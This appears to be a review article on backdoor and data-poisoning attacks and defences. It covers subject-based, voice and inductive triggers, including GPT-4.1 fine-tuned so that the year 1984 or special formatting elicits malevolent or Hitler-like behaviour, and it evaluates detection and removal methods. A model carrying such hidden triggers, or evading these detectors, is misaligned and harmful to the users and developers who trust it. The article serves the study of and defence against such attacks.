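Comparison examples in the training data can also become triggers. The original version of the same task paired "Current year: 2023" with secure code. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on this data, the phrase became a second trigger, for secure code, and prompts with no year produced insecure code 40% to 70% of the time. They removed the phrase from the data for their main tests.

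Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their study focuses on fixed triggers. In its summary, Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the answer is also fixed, and that it may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their models.

The scanner's steps suggest why a trigger defined by its meaning would be harder to find. Questions about one politician would probably share a name that the search could recover, but questions about grief or debt might share no string. The attention score also depends on the trigger being distinct from the rest of the prompt, which is impossible when the trigger is the whole prompt. The recovered examples might still help a person who noticed that they were all about one subject.

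### Subjects and unfamiliar news as triggers

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared word triggers with subject triggers. The words included "truck" and "honestly", and the subjects were abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. The backdoors were meant to make answers about the subject more negative or more positive. Another language model rated how negative each answer was, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Without a backdoor, their main model, Llama 2, scored 0.13.

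Backdoors for negative answers raised the average score to between 0.17 and 0.22 with word triggers, and to between 0.21 and 0.48 with subject triggers. Das and colleagues conclude that subject triggers are generally more effective for negative bias. But the two highest averages, 0.37 and 0.48, came from a method that used training answers written by GPT-4, a more capable model. The other subject-trigger methods used Llama 2's own answers and averaged 0.21 to 0.29, only slightly higher than the word triggers. The quality of the training answers may therefore explain much of the difference.

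Backdoors meant to make Llama 2 more positive barely worked with either kind of trigger. The lowest negativity score was 0.10, only 0.03 below the score without a backdoor. The model was already fairly positive about these subjects, which left little room for change.

These scores cover only questions about the chosen subject, so they don't measure false activation. A backdoor for questions about Joe Biden might also affect answers about his vice-president, his party or American presidents in general. Most backdoored models scored within five percentage points of the original on a general knowledge test, but that test is multiple-choice, so it would not show a change of tone on related subjects.

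Texts on different subjects can also activate the same backdoor. Price and colleagues (2024), in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, trained models with backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training cut-off. These headlines can be about an election, a flood or a football match, and may have no words in common, but they all describe events missing from the model's training data. Which headlines act as triggers therefore depends on the model, since another model with more recent training data may have been trained on reports of the same events.

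### One person's voice as the trigger

For speech models, the closest equivalent to "every photograph of one person" is every recording of one person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that transcribe speech. Whenever a chosen person spoke, the model was meant to write "I am hacked" instead of their words. The main target was the actor Judi Dench.

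They tested the backdoor on 190 clips of her from recording sessions not used in training. Averaged over three training runs, OpenAI's Whisper-medium wrote the phrase for 90.2% of the clips, and Nvidia's Parakeet did so for 97.0%. When the target was one of four other actors, Whisper-medium's success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7%. These results show that a person's ordinary speech can trigger a backdoor, but some voices are much better triggers than others.

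Unlike the face-recognition experiments, the study also tested the effect on similar people. For each target, the researchers used a speaker-recognition model to choose the 16 speakers with the closest voices, and tested 20 clips of each. They did the same for speakers of the same gender, speakers with the same accent and a random group.

False activation was usually rare. In Whisper-medium, the Judi Dench backdoor responded to 2.8% of clips from the closest voices. The Naomi Watts backdoor responded to 10.9%, and those clips came from ten of the 16 speakers. In the larger version of Whisper, the Dench backdoor worked on 99.5% of her own clips but also on 7.2% of clips from the closest voices. Here too, the more effective backdoor responded to a wider range of inputs similar to the trigger.

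Krčo and colleagues conclude that vocal similarity alone cannot explain which speakers set off the backdoor. In the larger model, all 22 false activations among speakers with Dench's accent came from two people. However, the researchers measured similarity with a separate speaker-recognition model, and the backdoored model may represent the same voices differently.

The choice of test recordings also greatly affected how often the planted phrase appeared. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, a model that combines speech and language, never wrote the phrase for a standard set of audiobook recordings, but did so 19.46% of the time for FLEURS, another standard collection. The researchers had used audiobooks from the first collection in training, so a tester with only those recordings would have missed the problem.

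Sound quality affected the backdoor less consistently. Added noise lowered its average success rate in Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 81.4%, and a simulated telephone line lowered it to 53.2%. The telephone result varied so much between the three training runs that the backdoor must have almost never worked in at least one of them.

### Scenes described in different words

An image generator converts a prompt into numerical features before drawing, so two descriptions of the same scene should have similar effects. In *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, the trigger is a combination of subject, action, object and setting, in any wording. The researchers first compared 11 descriptions of one scene in a model without a backdoor. The descriptions had similar text features, and the features that the drawing part of the model computed from these were even more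 similar.

The paper supports this with a short derivation. Let $T(y)$ be the text features of a prompt $y$, and let $W$ be the weights that convert them for the drawing part. If the features of two prompts $y$ and $y'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\|T(y)W - T(y')W\| \le \varepsilon\,\|W\|.$$

Prompts with nearly the same features must therefore have nearly the same effect. If someone changes $W$ so that one description produces the attacker's picture, close rewordings should produce it too. In the paper's tests, the backdoor worked on every trigger prompt.

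The paper also argues that the effect weakens as prompts become less similar to the trigger. The inequality does not prove this, because it only limits how much the effects of similar prompts can differ. Two very different prompts could still have the same effect. The test with incomplete descriptions is better evidence, since false activation generally fell as the descriptions became less similar to the trigger. But the researchers had trained the model to respond normally to fragments of the scene. The results therefore show how far such training can confine a backdoor, which might spread further without it.

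### Triggers that never appear in the training data

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues described "inductive backdoors", in which neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour appears in the training data. The model infers both from its existing knowledge.

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on benevolent goals that match the good Terminator, the robot Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *Terminator 2* and later films. When they set the year to 1984 in a prompt, the model adopted malevolent goals, the opposite of those in its fine-tuning data, which never mentioned that year. The first film is set in 1984, and Schwarzenegger plays a malevolent Terminator in it. The model's original training had presumably covered the films, so it could connect the goals with the character and the character with 1984.

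Their second experiment tests this kind of inference more precisely, because each trigger has one correct answer. The training prompts contained strings of digits with a US president's number in a fixed position, and the model learned to act as that president. For example, the string "57201609" contains 16, which stands for Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents out of the training data and tested the model on those presidents' numbers.

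Training runs succeeded or failed depending on the random seed. In the successful runs, accuracy on the missing presidents rose rapidly from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data. The training loss, which measures how well a model fits its training examples, showed no matching change. A developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed that the model had acquired triggers that were not in its training data.

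Betley and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a related experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that used outdated, 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century in other contexts too, and said that the United States had 38 states. Two hypotheses fit the training data equally well. Either the speaker always belongs to the 19th century, or the speaker does so only when naming birds. Bayes' rule says that

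$$P(h \mid D) \propto P(D \mid h)\,P(h),$$

where $h$ is a hypothesis about the speaker and $D$ is the training data. Since $P(D \mid h)$ is the same for both, the result depends on $P(h)$, how plausible each hypothesis was before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 had learned from many texts by 19th-century speakers, but probably from none by people who lived in the 19th century only when they talked about birds.

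Betley and colleagues think that similar arguments apply to their other experiments. The Terminator argument needs one more step, because a robot that is kind in every year is also a plausible character. The training goals must have matched the Terminator well enough to outweigh that simpler possibility. The researchers describe their account as an after-the-fact explanation and have no general theory that predicts what a model will infer from a given dataset.

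In another of their experiments, the training data contained the trigger but no examples of the harmful behaviour. It included 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner, none of which was unique to him. The examples with these facts had distinctive formatting and made up only 3% of the data. The fine-tuned model behaved like Hitler only when a prompt used that formatting.

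These results imply that a search of the training data can miss a backdoor. A reviewer could read every Terminator example, find no mention of 1984 and no malevolent goal, and approve a dataset that produces the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner starts from text that the model has memorised, so it might recover only the same benevolent examples. Betley and colleagues did not test data filters or backdoor detectors, so these conclusions rest only on the content of the data.

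A reviewer who recognised the Terminator might think of testing the year 1984, but that would require considering how the model could generalise from the data, given its earlier training, as well as looking for suspicious words. Even without an attacker, a company that fine-tuned a chatbot on a film hero's lines might accidentally train it to act like a villain in some situations, and this flaw would be just as hard to find by reading the data.

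## Can poisoned examples be found in the data, or their effect trained away?

Developers can look for poisoned examples before they train a model, or try to remove the effect afterwards. Most methods for either came from research on pattern triggers, where hundreds of training examples share a mark. An attack that uses a few ordinary photographs with wrong labels leaves much less evidence for these methods to use. Checking the data also won't catch an attacker who edits the weights directly, as Zehavi and colleagues did with their face recognisers.

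### Counting labels and removing outliers

Chen and colleagues tried to detect poisoning in their face data by counting the pictures under each name, since an attacker has to add some to the target label. But the counts were already very uneven, and the average person had about 470 pictures, so five more would not stand out.

In the other check, the researchers looked for unusual pictures. They averaged all the training pictures, measured how far each one was from this average in pixel values, and removed the furthest 5%, about 30,000 pictures. None of them was poisoned.

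A natural photograph with the wrong name passes this check because its pixels are ordinary and the check doesn't use names. The poisoned photograph came from the same collection of videos as the rest, so it was no more likely than any other to be among the furthest 5%.

Comparing each label with the labels of similar pictures is more likely to work. Dey and Islam's version of this check worked well on falsely labelled dogs when it used features from a separate network. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a similar defence against feature collisions. But if the poison is five copies of one photograph, each copy's four nearest neighbours are probably the other copies, which have the same false label, so the defender has to compare more than four neighbours or merge near-duplicates first.

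### Activation clustering

Activation clustering looks for two separate groups of examples under one label. A different team, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a network gives genuine and poisoned examples the same label for different reasons. It might label one picture "speed limit" because it shows a speed limit sign, and another because it shows a stop sign with a sticker. The method has five steps:

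1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through the network and record its features in the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by label and compress each feature vector to ten numbers.
4. Divide the examples under each label into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that makes clusters as compact as possible.
5. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The last step is necessary because k-means produces two clusters even from clean data. A quick test is to compare the clusters' sizes. In these experiments, the examples under a clean label never split more unevenly than 70 to 30, so a cluster with much less than 30% of the examples is suspicious. A slower but more reliable test is to retrain the network without one cluster and then use it to classify the examples left out. Genuine examples should mostly get their own label again, while poisoned ones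 should get the label of the category they came from.

When 10% of the pictures labelled as each digit were poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned pictures from genuine ones with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method also found every poisoned example among road signs and film reviews, where the poisoned share was between 10% and 33%.

Five copies of a photograph among 400 genuine pictures would make up only 1.2% of a label. K-means minimizes the squared distances within clusters, and splitting the genuine pictures by pose or lighting may reduce those distances more than separating the five copies. By a rough calculation, if the genuine features follow a bell curve, the copies would have to lie about seven standard deviations from the genuine average for separating them to be the better split. Training can also bring the copies closer to the genuine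 pictures, because it pulls examples with the same label together.

The method has failed on other subtle triggers. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, it separates the groups poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied it to weaknesses that nobody had planted. The two clusters were not noticeably more distinct when a set of clean pictures also included pictures that exploited these weaknesses.

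### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for one direction in feature space along which poisoned examples stand out. For each label, they average the feature vectors and find the direction $v$ in which the vectors vary most. Each example $x_i$ then gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

where $R(x_i)$ is its feature vector and $\bar{R}$ is the average. The score is high for examples far from the average in that direction. The defender sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring examples, and retrains the network.

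This works because a group of poisoned examples increases the spread of the features in the direction of that group. Adding cars with a coloured mark to the training pictures of cats raised the spread along the main direction from 1,017 to 1,884, while the next largest spread rose only from 892 to 1,031.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 genuine training pictures per label, by adding 250 or 500 marked pictures to one label. The method usually removed all or nearly all of the marked pictures, and in the worst case left 57 of 250. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as on a clean network. The method still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one label, so variety among the genuine pictures does not necessarily defeat it.

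The number of poisoned pictures matters more. Tran and colleagues prove that the groups are separable if

$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average features of the genuine and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label. The smaller the share, the further apart the groups must be. The table applies this formula to their tests and to three whole-input triggers.

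| Poisoned examples | Genuine examples with that label | Poisoned share (%) | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 marked pictures | 5,000 | 9.1 | 8σ |
| 250 marked pictures | 5,000 | 4.8 | 11σ |
| 784 Southwest aircraft labelled "truck" | 5,000 | 13.6 | 7σ |
| 27 green cars labelled "bird" | 5,000 | 0.5 | 33σ |
| 5 copies of one photograph | 400 (assumed) | 1.2 | 22σ |

The aircraft and green cars come from attacks on federated learning, so those two rows are based on the assumption that the same pictures were in an ordinary dataset. The method may also succeed at shorter distances, because the formula gives a condition that is sufficient but not necessary. But that condition is much harder to meet for a handful of pictures than for the hundreds in the tests. Abbasi and colleagues similarly conclude that many standard ways of cleaning data work against marks reused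 on many pictures but work poorly against triggers specific to one sample.

### Can a method tell a backdoor from a natural feature?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that no method can find backdoors without assuming something about them. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", although nobody planted this behaviour. The researchers planted a similar weakness by pasting hats onto pictures of cats and keeping the correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network towards "cat". A dataset could contain many cats in hats by chance, so the data alone cannot show whether somebody planted the pattern.

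Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poisoned examples separate from genuine ones in feature space. Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. By a feature they mean any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a red square. Let $g(k)$ measure how strongly a network supports the given label on an example with the feature, after training on $k$ other examples that have it. The feature's strength is the effect of one more example:

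$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of training examples.

To estimate strength, they trained 100,000 networks per experiment, usually on random halves of CIFAR-10, and calculated how much each training example affected the networks' answers on the others. They then searched for groups of examples that reinforced one another, removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in one experiment) and retrained. In eight experiments with added patterns, the new networks correctly classified 83% to 85% of pictures with the trigger. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Activation clustering made little difference in most of these experiments. With spectral signatures, accuracy on pictures with the trigger ranged from 13% to 86%.

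A single mislabelled photograph could meet the assumption, since a few copies can change the network's answer completely. But strength can also disappear when there is more poison than needed. In one experiment, half of the poisoned examples were enough to produce the full effect, so adding one more changed nothing and the strength was close to zero. Training the networks on 30% of the data made the estimate useful again. Five copies of a photograph could cause the same problem if two or three are enough to change the answer.

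Using a natural kind of input as the trigger raises a more basic difficulty, because genuine rare examples can be strong features too. Khaddaj and colleagues mention a rare dog breed, where one more picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Green cars labelled "bird" and pictures of an unusual bird are both small groups that differ from most birds, and the examples within each group reinforce each other. A person can tell the groups apart by looking at the pictures, so the method might be useful for choosing which groups a person should inspect, but deleting them automatically could remove rare genuine examples along with the poison.

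### Letting many models vote

A voting defence limits how much any one training example can matter, so it doesn't need to identify the poisoned ones. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate groups and trains one network on each. A fixed rule assigns each picture to a group, for example by the sum of its pixel values. The networks then vote on every new input. An added example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

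Suppose 101 networks vote on a photograph of an office visitor, with 70 votes for his own name and 31 for the director's. Five poisoned examples can change at most five votes, so the closest possible result is 65 to 36. An attacker would need to change 20 votes to win by 51 to 50. In general, the vote withstands

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or removed examples, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down. Here the answer is 19 in either case. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so the vote withstands nine altered examples.

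The guarantee covers whole-input triggers as well as patterns, if the attacker can only change the data. It means only that this number of changes could not have altered the winning label, which may still be incorrect.

Levine and Feizi also built a version for attackers who can change only labels. Each network trains on all the images but uses the labels for only one group of them. The table shows how many changes the defences were guaranteed to withstand on at least half of the test images.

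| Dataset | Added or removed examples | Changed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | over 500 | over 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | over 300 |

A guarantee against nine poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 would cover an attack that uses five copies of a photograph, but not one that uses 27 green cars. The version for changed labels would cover the 225 examples that Xu, Yang and colleagues used for their backdoor. However, these guarantees apply to only half of the test images. The votes on unusual pictures are probably closer, and targeted poisoning also changes the predictions for those pictures most easily.

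### What voting costs

Each network in a vote learns from only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy. If CIFAR-10 were split into 101 groups, each network would train on about 50 pictures per category. The drop in accuracy can be severe when examples depend on one another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks that classify linked items. In its experiments, dividing the links among more than about 30 networks made the vote less accurate than a simple network that ignored the links.

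Defences against poisoned examples do the most harm to learning from rare genuine ones. A voting defence that stops 19 poisoned pictures from changing the result also stops 19 correct ones from doing so. A system that resists 27 green cars labelled "bird" may also fail to learn from 27 correctly labelled pictures of an unusual bird. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly note that many features important for accuracy appear in only a few training examples. Krum also rejects honest participants with unusual aircraft.

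The amount of computation is easier to reduce. A vote among 16 full-sized networks takes 16 times as much computation per answer as one network. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) divide the width of each network's layers by the square root of the number of networks. Computation grows roughly with the square of the width, so the total should stay about the same as for one full-sized network. On 1.28 million small ImageNet pictures, 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. But the narrow networks took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 pictures, compared with 15 seconds for the wide one. Processing more pictures at once reduced these times to 78 and 14 seconds.

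Later methods offer stronger guarantees. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several networks in a controlled way. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the networks learn as much as possible from little data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyses how each network responds to changed labels. This gives tighter guarantees with far fewer groups, though the exact analysis applies only to sufficiently wide networks.

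Voting can also give more protection than anyone can prove. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), 20 small language models voted on each token. The attacker had manipulated 10% of the training data, so every model had probably been trained on some poisoned examples. An attack aimed at the subject of Donald Trump succeeded only 1.49% of the time, compared with 35.7% against a single model.

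### Unlearning, fine-tuning and pruning

A developer who finds the poisoned examples can delete them and retrain the model from scratch. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues repaired their digit classifier more quickly by correcting the false labels and continuing to train on those examples, which took 14 epochs instead of 80. The error rate on test pictures with and without the trigger fell from about a third to under 2%.

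This is a simple form of unlearning, or removing the effect of particular training examples without repeating all the training. Exact unlearning requires little retraining in a voting system. If a developer finds five poisoned photographs in a system of 101 networks, at most five networks need retraining. In a single network, correcting the labels of those photographs might not correct the response to other pictures of the same man.

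A developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can fine-tune the model on trusted data, which may also change its answers on the trigger. Fine-pruning, as Chen, Carvalho and colleagues describe it, first removes units that are inactive on clean inputs until accuracy falls to a set limit, then fine-tunes what remains. It needs trusted data, and the model loses some accuracy.

Pruning helps most if the backdoor depends on units that do nothing else. A single-photograph backdoor doesn't seem to need such units, since retraining only the last layer of VGG-Face was enough to create one. In a network trained from scratch, a memorised false label may depend on only a few units, as *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* found. Pruning those units might remove the backdoor, but finding them requires the mislabelled example.

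### How long memorised images last

The best evidence on how well fine-tuning removes backdoors triggered by whole images comes from watermarks, which are backdoors that owners plant in their own models. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, chose 100 abstract pictures unrelated to the network's task and gave each a random label. They added two of these pictures to every batch of 100 training pictures. An owner who suspects that another network is a copy can run the 100 pictures through it and count how many receive the planted labels.

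On CIFAR-10, the network would have trained on each abstract picture about 600 times, close to the estimated 500 for the five copies of the face photograph combined. It gave every abstract picture the planted label, while a network without the watermark did so for only 7% of them. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 93.8%, slightly higher than without the watermark.

The researchers then fine-tuned the networks with as many examples and epochs as in the original training. They adjusted either only the last layer or all layers, sometimes after replacing the last layer's weights with random numbers. Watermarks planted from the start of training largely survived the fine-tuning. Those added to an already trained network were less durable, and one on CIFAR-100 weakened dramatically when the researchers reset the last layer and retrained the whole network.

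Training on a different dataset weakened even the durable watermarks. Adi and colleagues measured what remained by putting the original last layer back after this training. A network trained on CIFAR-10 and then on another set of photographs still gave 72% of the planted labels. The figure was 62% for a network first trained on CIFAR-100, and 24% for one trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. An ImageNet network without the watermark gave none of the planted labels, so even 24% is clear evidence that part of the watermark remained.

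A backdoor triggered by a photograph of a man would probably fade faster than one triggered by an abstract picture, because fine-tuning data is more likely to contain correctly labelled pictures similar to the photograph. Similarly, the backdoor triggered by green cars faded faster than the one triggered by striped walls, which are rarer. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) studies deliberate removal, which is a stronger test than ordinary fine-tuning. Still, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model should not assume that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor, especially one planted during the original training.

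### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can create a backdoor in language models, as it did in their digit classifier, even though it reduces the poisoned share of the data. They told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. Each request contained the name Michael, and the answers contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German.

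The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, in response to requests that did not mention Michael. After fine-tuning on this mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when an ordinary question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training does not explain the change, since the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

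The explanation is the same as for the digits. Clarke and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the poisoned lists alone links German to the number task, which is more prominent than the name. The clean lists rule out the task and leave the name. The researchers' simplified model predicts that the share of the behaviour that appears with the trigger is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

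where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly fine-tuning resists changing the response to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give about 3%. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean lists raises this to 76%, while unrelated data ($q = 0$) leaves it at 3%.

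The experimental results are consistent with the prediction about matching. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean lists, the model produced no German. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, the modern names of the same birds were the closest match and the most harmful clean data.

The effect appeared in small models, and nearly all the language experiments trained adapters instead of all the weights. When the researchers trained all the weights of another model, the German answers usually disappeared in later epochs. They also cite earlier studies in which clean data weakened a backdoor or made no difference. Still, the results show that a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone can miss a backdoor that appears when the batch is combined with the rest of the data.

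If the trigger is any photograph of one man, the same explanation suggests that only correctly labelled pictures of him would reliably help, though this is untested. Pictures of other people in the same settings could strengthen the backdoor, as in the kitchen example. A developer who doesn't know whose face is the trigger can't deliberately choose the right pictures.

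## Can a defender tell from the model alone that it has a backdoor?

People who download a finished model usually have its weights and perhaps a small set of correctly labelled pictures, but they can't see the data it learned from. Most methods for checking such a model look for a pattern that changes the label of any picture it is added to. A whole-input trigger has no such pattern, so these methods tend to miss it. Comparing the model with others known to be clean works better, but it requires much more than the model itself.

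### Searching for the smallest trigger

Trigger inversion starts from a label and searches for a pattern that makes the model produce it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) bases this method on the idea that a backdoor creates a shortcut to that label. Making a clean face recogniser identify everyone as the same person normally takes a large change to each photograph, so if a small white square is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

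The search uses a pattern $\Delta$ of colours and a mask $m$, which assigns each pixel a number from 0 to 1. Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was. The altered picture is

$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta.$$

For each label $t$, a program looks for the pattern and mask that minimise

$$\sum_x \ell(t, x') + \lambda |m|,$$

where $\ell$ is large when the network is far from answering $t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program adjusts $\lambda$ so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures. This gives one candidate trigger per label.

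The last step is to check whether any label has an unusually small candidate. The anomaly index measures how far a candidate's size is from the median, relative to how much the sizes usually vary. For example, if the median is 100 pixels and the usual variation is 15, a 16-pixel candidate has an index of 84/15, or 5.6. The method flags small candidates with an index above 2.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six networks with pattern triggers. All six had an index above 3, while their clean counterparts were all below 2. The search often found a different trigger from the attacker's. In one network, the planted square covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a pattern elsewhere in the picture, with a mask that added up to 311. On a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, the method flagged the attacker's target label but also 23 labels that had no backdoor.

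Some backdoors affect only one category of picture, such as stop signs. To find these, a defender has to search every pair of original and target labels, nearly a million searches for a network with 1,000 labels. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, reduce the work by giving each search two short rounds and then spending most of the remaining time on the most promising ones. Their method, K-Arm, also runs these searches in reverse to distinguish planted triggers, which usually work in only one direction, from natural similarity between categories. Because cats and dogs are naturally similar, a small patch that turns cats into dogs usually has a counterpart that turns dogs into cats.

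### Why a whole-input trigger leaves little to find

Inversion relies on the trigger being small. If a 16-pixel square gives every picture the target label, the smallest pattern that does so has at most 16 pixels. When the trigger is one photograph, the only pattern certain to work is the complete photograph, which replaces all 1,024 pixels of a 32-by-32 picture. Every label in a clean network also has a pattern of that size, since pasting a complete picture of a truck over anything gives "truck". The target label therefore need not stand out.

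A backdoor triggered by a natural kind of input may leave more for a defender to find. For example, if the network has learned to recognise one airline's aircraft by their colour scheme, a patch in those colours might trigger the backdoor on other pictures.

These methods were designed for pattern triggers. Wang, Yao and colleagues define a backdoor by a trigger added to an input, and count a photograph of Barack Obama labelled "Bill Gates" as ordinary poisoning. Shen and colleagues exclude large triggers. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues add that existing inversion methods assume a fixed pattern in the picture and miss triggers such as a change of artistic style.

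Zhu, Ning and colleagues (*CLEAR*, 2021) tested four detectors, including Neural Cleanse, on networks with backdoors triggered by particular images. Some of the backdoors came from a false label and others from altered pictures, as in feature collisions. The detectors found none of the backdoors. Neural Cleanse returned patterns much like those it returns for clean networks.

### Searching for pockets in feature space

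Zhu and colleagues instead looked for a small region of feature space where the label differs from that of everything around it. Their program picks five pictures that the network confidently places in one category and uses their positions in feature space as starting points. It then moves the five points, keeping them close together, to look for positions where each point keeps its original label but their average has a different one. If more than half of these searches succeed, the program reports a backdoor.

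For networks that end in a single dense layer, the program uses features from before the last convolutional block. This matters because a final linear layer can't contain such a pocket, for the same reason that the bullseye method works.

With a falsely labelled image from CIFAR-10, the method detected 95% of the backdoored networks in which only the last layer had been retrained and 90% of those in which all layers had been retrained. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, the corresponding rates were 95% and 60%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for clean networks, which is a serious gap because the search might also find the adversarial weaknesses that clean networks have.

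The repair experiments are better evidence that the pockets are related to the backdoor. In the ImageNet networks with only the last layer retrained, fine-tuning on clean pictures left 95% of the false-label backdoors working. When the researchers added the pockets they had found to the fine-tuning data, with corrected labels, none of these backdoors still worked.

They also tested backdoors that covered many views of one car. Fine-tuning the last layer on clean pictures left 90% of these in place, compared with 24% of the backdoors that the same type of attack planted for a single image. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since a car backdoor counted as removed only if more than 90% of the views got their correct label again. Even so, a repair that works for one photograph may not work for every view of the object.

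### Comparing a model with trusted ones

Berta and colleagues studied backdoors triggered by natural kinds of input in a scenario they call mystery shopping. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and orders a model from a company that trains models for others. The authority supplies the data and knows the training recipe, so it can train clean and backdoored versions of the same model for comparison.

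The researchers trained 14 clean and 14 poisoned networks for each test. In the CIFAR-10 tests, they poisoned one category by adding all the pictures from an unrelated group in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with other categories. One network, for example, learned to label fruit and vegetables "horse". In the tests on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, the trigger was an ImageNet category outside that set. The poisoned networks gave the target label to about 90% of new trigger pictures and were about as accurate as the clean networks on ordinary pictures.

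These attacks used far more poisoned data than the earlier attacks that used green cars or copies of one photograph. A CIFAR-100 group has 2,500 training pictures, half as many as the poisoned category's own 5,000.

To compare two networks, the method gives both the same pictures. Each network produces a list of scores for every picture, with one score per label, and the method calculates the cosine distance between the two lists. The standard deviation of these distances across all the pictures is the distance $d$ between the networks. A suspicious network $\theta$ then gets the score

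$$s(\theta) = \text{median}_i \; d(\theta, \theta_i),$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the clean reference networks. If the score exceeds a threshold, the authority reports a backdoor. It sets this threshold using its own clean and poisoned networks.

The researchers measured success with Youden's J, which is

$$J = \text{share of poisoned models caught} + \text{share of clean models cleared} - 1.$$

If a method labels all 14 clean networks as clean and flags 12 of the 14 poisoned ones, $J$ is $12/14 + 14/14 - 1$, or 0.86. A perfect method scores 1. Random guessing scores 0 on average, and labeling every model clean also scores 0.

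The table gives J for ordinary networks and "hardened" ones, which the researchers trained on slightly altered pictures to resist adversarial examples. The reference comparison used ordinary test pictures. For Ex-Ray and SCALE-UP, the table gives the best result among the sets of pictures tried. A dash means the study reports no result.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, hardened | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, hardened |
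|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference models | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Ex-Ray | – | – | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | – | – |

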